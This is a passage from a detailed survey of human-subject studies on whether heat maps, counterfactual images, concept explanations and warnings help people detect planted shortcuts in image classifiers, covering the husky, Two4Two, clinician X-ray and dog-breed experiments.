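The plain gradient map did badly, although SmoothGrad, which is only an average of such maps, did well. Colin and colleagues suggest that the difference has to do with the size of the feature. The gradient can jump from one pixel to the next, so a large area such as snow shows up as many separate specks. The viewer can't tell whether the model is using one big region or some combination of small details. Averaging removes much of this noise.

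Colin and colleagues measured a map's simplicity by how well it compresses as a JPEG file, and the simplest maps were the most useful on the husky task. Maps that reflected the model more accurately were not reliably more useful. Some of the methods that do best when researchers test accuracy by blanking out the top-ranked pixels were among the least useful to people.

Of the five studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that heat maps can reveal a planted shortcut. Its main limit is that it measures only whether participants can predict the model's answers. Those who predict correctly have learned to answer "wolf" when there is snow, but they may not have put the rule into words or thought of it as a flaw.

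### Clinicians and a model that judged age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps on people who might use them in practice, in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

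Each clinician was to judge two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions.

The researchers trained one biased model to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so it gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a map that highlights the collar bones and the spine should worry a clinician.

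Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed this as follows:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps offset about 2.3 points of the damage from the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), but the difference was not statistically significant. The upper end of the interval is more than half of the damage, so the study doesn't prove that the maps are useless. Still, a hospital can't count on them to protect clinicians from a biased model.

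The study scored diagnoses, which indicate only indirectly whether people found the shortcut. A clinician could have noticed that the map was odd and still let the prediction sway them, much as the testers of the dog model noticed odd maps without firmly rejecting the model. Or the clinician may have seen highlighted bones and not known what the highlighting meant. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

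Clinicians also seem to gain little from maps when the model is sound. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI model's predictions and to 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant.

### When did heat maps help?

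The two clearest successes involve snow. Snow is easy to see, lies beside the animal rather than on it, and appeared in the photographs that participants studied. People have trouble finding a shortcut with heat maps when any of these three conditions is missing.

A shortcut that fills the whole picture has no particular location for a heat map to mark. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises "retro" photographs by their sepia tint. LIME can't explain this model by switching patches on and off, because every patch has the tint.

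Knowing where a shortcut is in the image may also not be enough to identify it, as with the colour of a *Two4Two* animal. A viewer who sees highlighted snow can name the shortcut at once, but one who sees highlighted bones has to think of bone density and then connect it to age.

A heat map can only mark what is in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a network to tell sheep from cows, using a red patch as a shortcut for sheep. The network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture could not reveal the shortcut, because the patch was not there. The researchers found it by looking for the training images that had most influenced the prediction, which were sheep with the patch. People who use heat maps to inspect a model's mistakes may therefore miss a shortcut, because it may be absent from those pictures.

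Still, these conditions are not enough. A caption is visible, separate from the cab and present in every picture, but the workers did no better than guessing. The backgrounds behind the dogs also meet all three conditions, but the participants were unsure what to do about them.

The type of map may explain part of this. LIME, Occlusion and Grad-CAM all highlight whole regions, and people did well with them on the snow. The caption and dog studies used only maps that work pixel by pixel. SmoothGrad is an exception, a pixel-by-pixel map that did help people with the wolves. But neither the caption study nor the dog study tried Grad-CAM, the most useful method in the later husky test, so their results may understate how useful heat maps are in general.

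Another difference is that participants in both husky tests saw the model make telling mistakes, such as calling a husky in snow a wolf, so they had a reason to look for a flaw before they saw any map. The dog model's testers probably saw few such mistakes. None of the five studies compared people who knew there might be a shortcut with people who didn't. Adebayo and colleagues made that comparison in 2022.

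Results like these led some researchers to try concepts. Fel, who worked on the second husky test, concludes in his thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that heat maps are good enough to find biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. One explanation he explores is that they show which part of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. Adebayo and colleagues had already tried TCAV on a background shortcut in 2020. The score for the background concept suggested that TCAV might be able to expose the shortcut, but they did not show the scores to participants.

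## Do concept explanations work better than plain examples?

Before 2022, researchers who tested discovered concepts on people mostly asked them to assign images to concepts. This shows whether people can recognise a concept, but not whether they learn anything about the model from it. Sixt and colleagues set people the harder task of working out which features a network uses. They compared discovered concepts and counterfactual images with a grid of plain examples, and the people who saw concepts did worst by a wide margin.

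The network distinguishes Peekies from Stretchies, the two block animals in *Two4Two*. It relies on leg position, which defines the classes, and on two planted shortcuts, colour and block shape. It does not consistently use the background or the animal's posture.

### Three ways to look at one network

Every participant saw 50 images of animals in ten rows of five. What differed was how Sixt and colleagues chose or made the images.

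**The sorted grid** is the example baseline. It shows ordinary images that the network did not train on, arranged in five columns that each cover a fifth of the logit values. The column labels run from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.

**The counterfactual images** come from running the network backwards. This is impossible with an ordinary classifier, which loses information about the image on the way to its answer. Sixt and colleagues therefore built theirs from an invertible network, in which each list of features corresponds to exactly one image. Write $\varphi$ for the network and $z = \varphi(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The last step computes the logit from the features with a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$:

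$$f(x) = w \cdot z + b$$

To change the logit, they add a multiple $\alpha$ of the weight vector to the features and then invert the result to get a new image:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The new logit is $w \cdot (z + \alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\,(w \cdot w)$, so the right $\alpha$ gives any desired logit. Suppose there are only two features, with $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $z = (1, -2)$. The logit is $3 - 8 = -5$, which we can take to mean Peeky. Since $w \cdot w = 25$, choosing $\alpha = 0.4$ raises the logit by 10, to $+5$. The new features are $(2.2, -0.4)$, and inverting them gives a picture that the network classifies as a Stretchy.

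Moving along $w$ is also the shortest path in feature space to a given change in the logit. Each row of the display shows one animal at five points along such a path, from one class to the other. The image generator here is the exact inverse of the classifier, whereas most other counterfactual methods need a separate generator, which may not match the classifier. Sixt and colleagues also trained the network on a second objective, which keeps the inverted images realistic.

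**The discovered concepts** come from a method that Ruihan Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. Sixt and colleagues took a layer about halfway through the network, where each image has become an 8 × 8 grid of squares with a list of activations for each square. Stack all these lists as the rows of a matrix $A$. Matrix factorisation approximates it as a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$A \approx U V^\top$$

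Each column of $V$ is a recurring pattern of activations, and the entries of $U$ measure how strongly each pattern appears in each square. For one image, a pattern's strengths form a coarse map of where it occurs. Participants saw five example images per row with those regions highlighted.

Sixt and colleagues extracted ten patterns and kept the five that correlated most with the logit, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.34. Each concept alone could therefore linearly explain between 4% and 12% of the variation in the logit (the square of its correlation). Because the correlations were so weak, a row labelled "more Peeky" would have contained some Stretchies, so the researchers left such labels out and showed each concept in two consecutive rows.

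### The participants and their task

Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main tests before collecting any data. They expected counterfactuals to beat the sorted grid, because the grid doesn't clearly point out the relevant features. They expected concepts to do worse than the grid, because highlighting a region can't separate features that occupy the same region.

The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They had to be fluent in English, hold an academic degree, and have had at least 90% of their earlier work on the site approved. They earned £11.45 an hour on average, including a bonus of 40p for each correct answer.

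Each participant watched three short videos: one about the animals, one about machine learning, and one about how to find relevant features with their type of explanation. The example explanations in the videos showed different biases from those in the study, so they didn't reveal the answers. Comprehension questions followed each video, and anyone who failed a set twice was excluded.

Participants then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and wrote a short reason for each answer. The attributes were the legs' position, the animal's colour, the background, the shape of the blocks, and the animal's rotation or bending. Because the form listed every candidate, participants didn't have to think of colour themselves, which makes the task easier than looking for a flaw in a real model.

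Sixt and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, they tested only the sorted grid, with 50 people. In the second, they randomly assigned 240 people, 80 to each type of display. They had replaced another 63 people in the first study and 145 in the second who failed a check or ran out of time. Two annotators then read the written answers and removed people who had copied and pasted their reasons or badly misunderstood the task. This left 43 people in the first study and 192 in the second.

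The second round of exclusions was uneven, removing 9 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. Since the people removed seemed confused, the exclusions probably made the concept group look better.

### How accurate was each group?

The first study tested whether the task left room for improvement over plain examples, and it did. While 86.0% of participants correctly called the legs relevant, only 48.8% did so for colour (P < 0.0001). Block shape, at 74.4%, was not significantly harder than the legs.

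Colour was similarly hard to find in the other samples that used a sorted grid. In the second study, 59.2% of the grid group found it. Schuessler and colleagues reported 43% in 2021, using a grid with three times as many images. The 2021 dataset and rating scale were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but adding more examples doesn't seem to solve the problem.

These are the results of the second study, as the percentage of correct answers:

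| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **All five** | | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

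(In the text of their paper, Sixt and colleagues put the concept group's accuracy at 31.7%, but the five attributes average 32.2%.)

The concept group did far worse than the grid group, as predicted (P < 0.001, effect size 0.778). The prediction about counterfactuals was not confirmed, because their overall lead of 3.7 points over the grid was not statistically significant (P = 0.441).

The overall score understates the benefits of the counterfactuals, though, because gains and losses on different attributes partly cancel out. The counterfactuals helped people find the legs (P < 0.001) and the colour shortcut (P = 0.033), but made them worse at dismissing the background (P = 0.033). Sixt and colleagues corrected for the number of tests but had not registered the comparisons of single attributes in advance, so the colour result is promising but not settled.

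### Hits and false alarms

Accuracy counts both finding what the network uses and dismissing what it doesn't. Sixt and colleagues don't report these separately, but we can calculate both from their figures. The hit rate is the average accuracy for legs, colour and shape. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the average accuracy for background and posture. For the grid group, the hit rate is (85.9 + 59.2 + 93.0) / 3 = 79.4%, and the false-alarm rate is 100 − (95.8 + 70.4) / 2 = 16.9%.

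| Group | Hits | False alarms | Share of all answers that were "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 79% | 17% | 54% |
| Counterfactuals | 91% | 25% | 65% |
| Concepts | 37% | 75% | 52% |

The concept group scored 32.2%. Tossing a coin would score 50% on average, and answering "relevant" every time would score 60%, because three of the five attributes are relevant. So the group was not just guessing; its members were twice as likely to call an attribute relevant when the network did not use it consistently as when it did.

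Participants answered "relevant" about half the time, so they suspected the wrong things rather than being too suspicious or too trusting in general. Of the 59, 27 were right about the legs, which is about what guessing would give, but only 11 were right about the background, which is far too few to be chance.

Counterfactuals gave more hits than the grid but also more false alarms. That is probably a good trade for an engineer. She can test a wrong suspicion about the background by changing it in some images and seeing whether the output changes consistently, but nothing prompts her to look again if she misses the colour shortcut.

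### What people made of the highlighted regions

The written answers help explain the concept group's misses. As with heat maps, a highlighted animal could indicate any of its attributes. One participant noted "rows in which the animal is highlighted but not the background" and concluded that the cause could be colour, shape or rotation. This reasoning is sound, but the display has no further information to narrow down the cause.

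In 38 cases, participants also made the reasonable but wrong assumption that a relevant feature would be highlighted completely and in every image. One person argued that if leg position mattered, the system would highlight only the legs and the nearby part of the spine. Since the highlights covered at least the whole animal, this person took them as evidence that leg position didn't matter. But the relevant feature is the position of the legs relative to the spine, which no single patch of the image contains.

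Another 20 people in the concept group counted how often they saw evidence for a feature. Counting works in the sorted grid, where the frequency of red animals in each column reflects the network's output. It works badly with concepts only weakly related to the output, because a feature can appear often in the highlighted examples without affecting the classification much.

The false alarms are harder to explain. In the concept group, 81% wrongly called the background relevant, although a method that highlights regions should do best there because the background is the one attribute that does not overlap with the animal. One possible reason is that each square of the coarse 8 × 8 map covers a sizeable part of the picture, so a highlight centred on the animal will often include some of the background. The remark that the highlights covered "minimally the entire animal" fits this explanation,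 but the published answers are not enough to tell whether it is correct.

### Rules with exceptions

Some mistakes had little to do with the type of explanation. In all three groups, some people expected every image to fit a rule. One person in the grid group reasoned that colour could not be relevant because both animals came in blue. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour shortcut.

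The colour shortcut was only a tendency, and it appeared mainly among animals whose legs were ambiguous. A participant in the counterfactual group described it correctly, writing that Peeky was "more likely to be blue" but that this was not always true.

Real shortcuts are also usually tendencies, so this mistake probably matters outside the laboratory. Counterfactuals may help because people don't have to compare frequencies. In the grid, a participant has to notice that one column has more red animals than the next, even though the animals also differ in posture, background and shape. In a counterfactual row, the same animal turns redder as the output moves towards Stretchy.

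Participants paid most attention to the grid's "very certain" and "unsure" columns, and 14 people were confused to find animals with clearly positioned legs under "unsure". Such an animal is a useful clue because it suggests that something other than the legs is affecting the output, but people tended to see it as a contradiction.

### Faint changes in the background

The counterfactuals had a different flaw. When Sixt and colleagues moved an animal from one class to the other, the background changed colour very slightly. Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 29 wrote that they noticed no change and called the background irrelevant. Of the 21 who noticed a change, 9 decided it was too small to matter and 12 concluded that the network used the background. In total, 13 people in the group got the background wrong, so the colour change accounts for nearly all of those errors.

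To measure the changes, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate each attribute from an image, using animals without planted shortcuts. Along a typical counterfactual path, leg position changed by 0.662 on its scale from 0 to 1, block shape by 0.624 and colour by 0.440, but the background changed by only 0.045. The 12 people who concluded that the network used the background had noticed this small change, but their answer was wrong and they didn't get the 40p bonus for it.

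*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that a good counterfactual should make changes large enough for people to notice and understand, and ideally should change only one concept per image. These goals conflict in the *Two4Two* counterfactuals, which meet the first for the relevant attributes but not the second, because legs, colour and shape all change together. The viewer then has to decide how large a change must be before it counts, and the display gives no threshold.

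The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much the network relies on an attribute. In the measurements, shape changed more than colour, although the network relies more on colour. This is probably because shape goes along with leg position in most of the training images, so an animal that becomes more like a Stretchy also tends to become rounder. The mismatch didn't lower anyone's score, because participants only had to say whether an attribute was relevant, not how relevant. But an engineer who used the images to decide which shortcut to fix first could get the order wrong.

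### Was it a fair test of concepts?

The concept group's very poor results could be due to concept explanations in general or only to the version tested here.

One complaint is that the concepts had too little to do with the network's output to reveal much, since none explained more than 12% of the variation in the logit. Sixt and colleagues chose the five most strongly correlated of their ten patterns, and they argue that their display gave the concepts a fair chance. But all ten were weak, and a better method might have found a pattern that matched colour. Other studies can face the same problem. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) finds that methods for discovering concepts can report high faithfulness to the model even though the explanations they show to users "do not clearly lead to the model's output".

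The choice of layer is another weak point. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) argue that the layer fixed in advance strongly affects which concepts a method finds, because concepts that are separate at one layer blend together at another. Sixt and colleagues chose their layer as a compromise between spatial detail and high-level information, and did not test other layers with human participants.

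Sixt and colleagues also had to alter the method because their invertible network has negative activations. The original method splits non-negative activations into non-negative parts, so the parts can only add up. Fel and colleagues credit this restriction with producing cleaner, more separate concepts. Sixt and colleagues dropped it, which lets patterns cancel each other out and makes each one harder to interpret. The network therefore suited the counterfactuals, which need it, better than it suited the concepts.

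The most obvious objection is that *Two4Two* is unfair to concept explanations. Sixt and colleagues designed it partly to challenge methods that highlight regions, and they predicted the outcome. They reply that overlapping features are common in real images. In photographs of faces, for example, the features that indicate race and gender lie in the same places. They argue that a method that performs poorly on *Two4Two* would probably also perform poorly on natural images with overlapping features. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't show that concepts would fail on a hospital tag, which occupies a separate part of the image. Overlap also can't explain why people did so badly on the background.

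The design also favours the sorted grid in one respect. The grid shows which attributes correlate with the network's output, but an attribute can correlate with the output without the network using it. If block shape had correlated with leg position but the network had ignored it, the columns would still have shown cubic animals on one side and round ones on the other, and participants would have wrongly called shape relevant. The study could not catch this mistake because in *Two4Two* the answer key counts every attribute linked to the class as relevant. The 93.0% for shape in the grid group is the least trustworthy figure, because the network relies on shape only weakly but the pattern is easy to see in the images.

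Finally, the study tested only discovered concepts. Sixt and colleagues did not include TCAV, which would have let a participant supply "red" as a concept and receive a score for it. That might have worked well, since the form already named colour as a candidate.

### Newer concept methods on huskies and wolves

Two later studies tested newer concept-discovery methods with human participants. Both used the husky test by Colin and colleagues, in which participants predict the answers of a model that relies on the background.

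Fel and colleagues tested their own method, CRAFT. It cuts images into crops, factorises their activations under the non-negative restriction, and shows the crops in which each resulting pattern is strongest. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT splits it up by repeating the process at an earlier layer on the images that contain it. It ranks concepts by randomly weakening them and measuring how much of the variation in the output depends on each one. It can also mark where a concept appears in an image, so it combines a concept explanation with a heat map.

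Fel and colleagues included ACE, the older method that groups similar image segments, for comparison. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, later tested ACE and Fel and colleagues' method against their own. VisionLogic finds a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce the model's prediction. For each feature, it blurs parts of the image until the feature switches off, then shows the user the part whose blurring switched it off. This checks that the region affects the feature, whereas older methods often rely on association alone.

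In the husky test by Geng and colleagues, 161 people passed the screening, with 25 to 40 in each group. These are the average accuracies over the three rounds of each study:

| What participants saw | Fel and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 61.6% | 68.2% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 60.5% |
| VisionLogic | not tested | 85.3% |

CRAFT nearly solved the task in one study. In the other, it did worse than plain examples, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both studies, the best method was the one the researchers had developed themselves.

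Part of the reason may be the display. Geng and colleagues drew boxes around regions for all three methods so that differences in presentation would not affect the comparison. But CRAFT relies on showing the crops that share a concept, and with a box on a single photograph, viewers must work out the common element themselves. The display also mattered in the CRAFT study, where participants who saw the concepts without the maps that locate them averaged 84.8%. This supports the objection that Sixt and colleagues, who leave the best design for each method to future work, tested only one display.

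The studies also differ in their control groups. Fel and colleagues seem to have compared new participants with an old control group, because their figures for examples alone and for heat maps are identical to those Colin and colleagues had published earlier. Geng and colleagues recruited a new control group, which did 6.6 points better than the old one. That difference is too small to explain CRAFT's reversal, but it means CRAFT's lead over plain examples may be somewhat overstated.

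VisionLogic's lead over plain examples is statistically significant (P = 0.03 after correction), so there is now decent evidence that a discovered-concept method can beat plain examples when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image. The other tasks in the same study had no planted shortcut. With otters and beavers, VisionLogic was ahead of plain examples, but not significantly. With two species of fox, where the aim is to understand the model's mistakes, no explanation did better than plain examples in either study.

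None of this overturns the *Two4Two* result, because nobody has tested whether CRAFT or VisionLogic helps people find a shortcut like colour. VisionLogic might struggle with one because blurring an animal removes its details but leaves much of its colour. A feature that responds to colour could therefore stay active however much of the animal the method blurs.

### Other tests with biased models

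A few other studies showed people explanations of biased models, but asked easier questions. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023), 24 participants compared concepts from two models that tell cats from dogs, one more biased than the other. They chose the model that seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for the task, and 77% of their answers favoured the less biased one. Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts carried some information about the bias. But the participants could compare two models and knew what a good one should look at, while the engineer with the knee radiographs has only one model.

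*DEXTER* (2025) presents a method that produces written reports about a classifier, and tests it on classifiers trained with and without a planted gender bias. In the test, 100 crowdworkers rated how well the reports reflected whether the bias was present. Unlike highlighted regions, a written report can name colour or gender outright. But the crowdworkers were rating the reports, which is a different task from using them to find a bias.

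*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also uses counterfactuals, but it tests whether feedback can repair a model, not whether people can discover what is wrong with it. A teacher looks at pairs of original and altered images and decides which altered images to add to the training data, to stop the model relying on a shortcut. In most of the experiments, the teacher is another network trained on data without the shortcut, and in a few it is a person.

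No outside team appears to have repeated the *Two4Two* study, although Sixt and colleagues published the network, the videos and the questionnaire. They estimate that comparing one new method with the sorted grid would cost about £1,400. Developers of a newer concept method could use this comparison to test whether it helps people see a shortcut that isn't confined to one region of the image.

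## Do people notice a shortcut they have not been told about?

The answer form in the *Two4Two* study listed colour as a candidate, but the engineer with the finished knee network has no such list. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tried to recreate her situation. They told only some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut, and asked all of them whether they would recommend the model.

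The 200 participants judged classifiers that sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 50 others said they were very familiar with the field. Another 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. About half of the 200 had trained a model.

Adebayo and colleagues decided at random who got the warning. They compared four aids:

- **SmoothGrad** heat maps.
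- **TCAV** scores. For the dogs, the ordinary concepts were floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour.
- **Influential training images**.
- **Predictions only**, which served as the control.

Some of the models were normal and some relied on a planted signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The scale comes from the 2020 heat-map study.

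### What people recommended

These are the median ratings. An asterisk marks a result that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Aid | Unwarned: normal model | Unwarned: spurious model | Warned: normal model | Warned: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

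Unwarned participants who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. Warning participants that there might be a shortcut did not help them find it in the predictions, as they gave the spurious model a 4 and the normal model, which should have scored higher, a 3.

With SmoothGrad, people gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious model a 3, with or without the warning. With influential training images, the median was 3 for both models, with or without the warning, so these images did not help people tell the normal model from the spurious one.

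TCAV is the only aid with a rating below the middle of the scale. Unwarned participants rated the two models 4 and 3, and warned participants rated them 3 and 2.

### Did the explanations help unwarned people?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for participants who had not been warned about the shortcut, because no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Rejection is a reasonable standard, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and a hospital whose reviewers are undecided may well use the model.

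The table can also be read more favourably. Unwarned participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4, while those who also saw any of the three explanations gave it a 3. All three results are significant. Someone who hesitates may look further before approving the model.

Unwarned participants who saw the influential training images also gave the normal model a median rating of 3, so the images made people more doubtful about both models instead of helping them notice the shortcut. SmoothGrad and TCAV did better, since only the spurious model's median dropped.

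But that drop is only one point, which is hard to interpret. The warned participants who saw only predictions also rated the two models one point apart, and they gave the spurious model the higher rating. SmoothGrad and TCAV probably made some unwarned people more doubtful about the spurious model, but not doubtful enough to reject it.

### Was it TCAV or the warning?

General suspicion may partly explain the median of 2 for warned participants with TCAV, which looks like the study's one clear success. Warned participants' median ratings were one point lower than unwarned participants' for both the spurious model and the normal model, so the gap between the models was one point in both groups. On these medians, warned participants were no better at telling the two models apart.

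Suspicion alone can't explain the results, because warned participants did not mark down every model. Those who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4, and those who saw SmoothGrad gave the normal model a 4. TCAV must have contributed something. Its scores may have lowered the spurious model's rating below the normal model's, and the warning may then have lowered both ratings enough for the spurious model to count as rejected. A sound model whose rating drops from 4 to 3 in this way may be delayed for no reason.

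TCAV also contributed less than it appears to, because it scores only the concepts that somebody supplies. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the ordinary concepts alone, they found no significant difference between the scores of spurious and normal models. A chart of only ears and head types would therefore not have helped participants detect the shortcut. But the researchers' published charts for hand radiographs also include bars for the planted signals, next to the parts of the hand that a radiologist would check.

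Warned participants therefore had a fairly easy job. They knew a shortcut was possible, and if their charts followed the same pattern, they only had to check whether the shortcut's bar was high. This makes TCAV useful for confirming a suspicion, but here the suspicion came from the researchers, who chose the concepts.

If the unwarned participants saw the same charts, their result is more worrying than it first appears, because they would have seen the shortcut's name and score and still given the model a 3. To reject the model, they would have had to realise that a dog classifier shouldn't respond to a tag, and nobody had told them to look for that kind of fault.

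It is also odd that the warning helped participants using SmoothGrad so little, because the researchers' own measurements show that heat maps mark a visible tag when the picture contains one. The researchers conclude that explanations can reveal a visible shortcut if the user knows about it in advance, but among their participants this held only for TCAV.

### What the medians leave out

Participants gave reasons for their ratings, but Adebayo and colleagues don't report how many named the planted signal, so we don't know whether anyone found the shortcut. This is the most important omission because, as in the 2020 study, a low rating doesn't prove that someone spotted it.

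A median can also hide disagreement. Suppose five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. The median of 3 looks like indecision, although two of the five firmly rejected the model. If those two had found the shortcut, the explanation would have been useful. The paper's box plots show the spread of the ratings, but not which participants had found the shortcut.

The asterisks are hard to interpret too. The researchers compared the average rating for each explanation with the average for predictions only. They also tested for differences among the four aids, correcting for the number of comparisons. They don't say which test each asterisk refers to, and they don't report the averages, the p-values or the size of each group. Unwarned participants gave the normal model a median of 4 both with SmoothGrad and with predictions only, yet the SmoothGrad result has an asterisk. Groups with the same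 median can have different averages. For example, ratings of 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and of 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 both have a median of 4, but their averages are 3.2 and 4.4. Without the study's averages, the reader can't tell which group was more favourable.

None of the reported tests compares warned with unwarned participants, although that comparison is what makes the study unusual. Readers can judge the warning's effect only by comparing medians in the table. If each participant used only one aid, there were eight groups of about 25 people, and a median from 25 people can easily shift a point by chance.

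The table also puts all spurious models in one category, so it doesn't show whether people did better with the tag or the stripes than with the blurred background. The researchers say TCAV worked for visible signals.

### Does a recommendation measure what people found?

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to be careful with ratings like these. In the study, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors recommended or rejected image classifiers on a similar five-step scale. Each classifier distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from another species, or pneumonia from a collapsed lung.

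The researchers invented both parts of each explanation. One was a highlighted region, which either matched what an expert would look at or did not. The other was a score between 0 and 1 for how accurately the explanation reflected the model, always close to 0 or 1. A region with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so a careful reader would not trust or distrust the model because of it.

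Doctors looking at X-rays and students whom the researchers had taught to tell the butterflies apart knew the task, and they based their ratings on whether the region looked right. People who didn't know the task tended to go by the score, but not all of those results were significant.

Most people know roughly what matters in a picture of a dog, so the participants in the 2022 study were probably closer to the experts. Judging a heat map by whether it looks right would help them when the map highlights a tag, but it would also lead them to mark down a sound model whose map looks messy and approve a flawed model whose map covers the dog.

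### How specific does a warning have to be?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison with the same aids, but other researchers have studied different kinds of warnings. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the most specific kind by giving some participants short descriptions of a model's systematic failures. The descriptions raised overall accuracy in two of three tasks, but brought no significant gain in the third, which used satellite images. When classifying birds, informed participants corrected one group of errors that most uninformed participants missed. The descriptions also led people to rely more on the model where no failure was described, so a warning about one flaw could make people less watchful for others.

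*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared warnings that revealed different amounts of information. The study used loan applications instead of images, and a model biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university and marked down women's colleges. The university is like a shortcut that people can easily see but may not recognise as one.

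Each of the 350 participants judged ten applicants with the model's predictions, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. The researchers then told everyone that the model was biased towards men and had accepted women at about 65% of the men's rate. They also told some participants with the university version which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

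Before the warning, the charts helped people recognise that the gender version was unfair, but did not help them recognise this for the university version. The charts showed a bar for the college, but people justified its influence. One wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

The results after the warning depended on what people learned:

| University version | Told only that the model was biased | Also told which colleges were linked to women |
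|---|---|---|
| Without charts | No significant change in perceived fairness | Rated the model less fair |
| With charts | Rated the model less fair | Rated the model less fair |

A vague warning therefore worked only together with an explanation, roughly as with TCAV in the dog study. Every participant got some warning between the two rounds, so part of the change could come from taking a second look or from a survey question about gender that everyone answered in between. But people who saw no charts and learned only of the bias also took a second look and answered that question, and their view of the model did not change significantly.

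People who recognised the bias did not necessarily correct for it. Before the warning, people who saw charts accepted fewer women than those who saw none, even in the gender version, where the charts had helped them see the unfairness. A participant in a shortcut test could likewise notice that a model uses a tag and conclude that the tag must be informative.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) had 59 participants rate a simulated classifier that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation for each decision was five other images that supposedly activated the classifier in a similar way. The classifier was using the features that stayed the same across all five images, not those that varied.

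An instruction video told participants that such images can be too similar, and that this raises doubts about whether the classifier will cope with new pictures. It used the recognition of dogs as an example and did not tell them to watch the background of the railway scenes. These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
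| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants sensibly preferred a classifier that used the three relevant features. They should also have rated it lower for using the background, but they rated it slightly higher, and the difference was not significant. Only 5 of the 59 people rated the classifier at least five points lower when the background stayed the same, while 14 rated it at least five points higher and the other 40 had no clear preference.

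The ratings were worst where a shortcut was most likely. When the images kept the person's action but varied the distance and direction, participants significantly preferred the background to stay the same. They were therefore giving better ratings to a classifier that relied on the background and ignored where the person stood and which way they faced.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question than the one on the screen. They may have judged whether the images matched in the ways that matter for danger, rather than what the classifier used. They would then have ignored the background, because it doesn't matter for danger. This would explain why a general warning had so little effect, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison, and participants were never asked directly whether the classifier used the background.

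Explanations may contain clues to an unknown shortcut that people can't see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports three experiments in which explanations from common methods contained substantial information about a shortcut that nobody had specified. A trained classifier could detect the shortcut from these explanations, even when the images being explained seemed unrelated to it, but human observers often could not.

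## Why do explanations fail to reveal an unknown shortcut?

When people miss a shortcut, either the explanation contained no sign of it or they didn't recognise the sign. Participants' ratings can't distinguish these cases, so Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also directly compared the explanations each method produces for models that rely on a planted signal with those it produces for models that don't.

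### Three measures that need no participants

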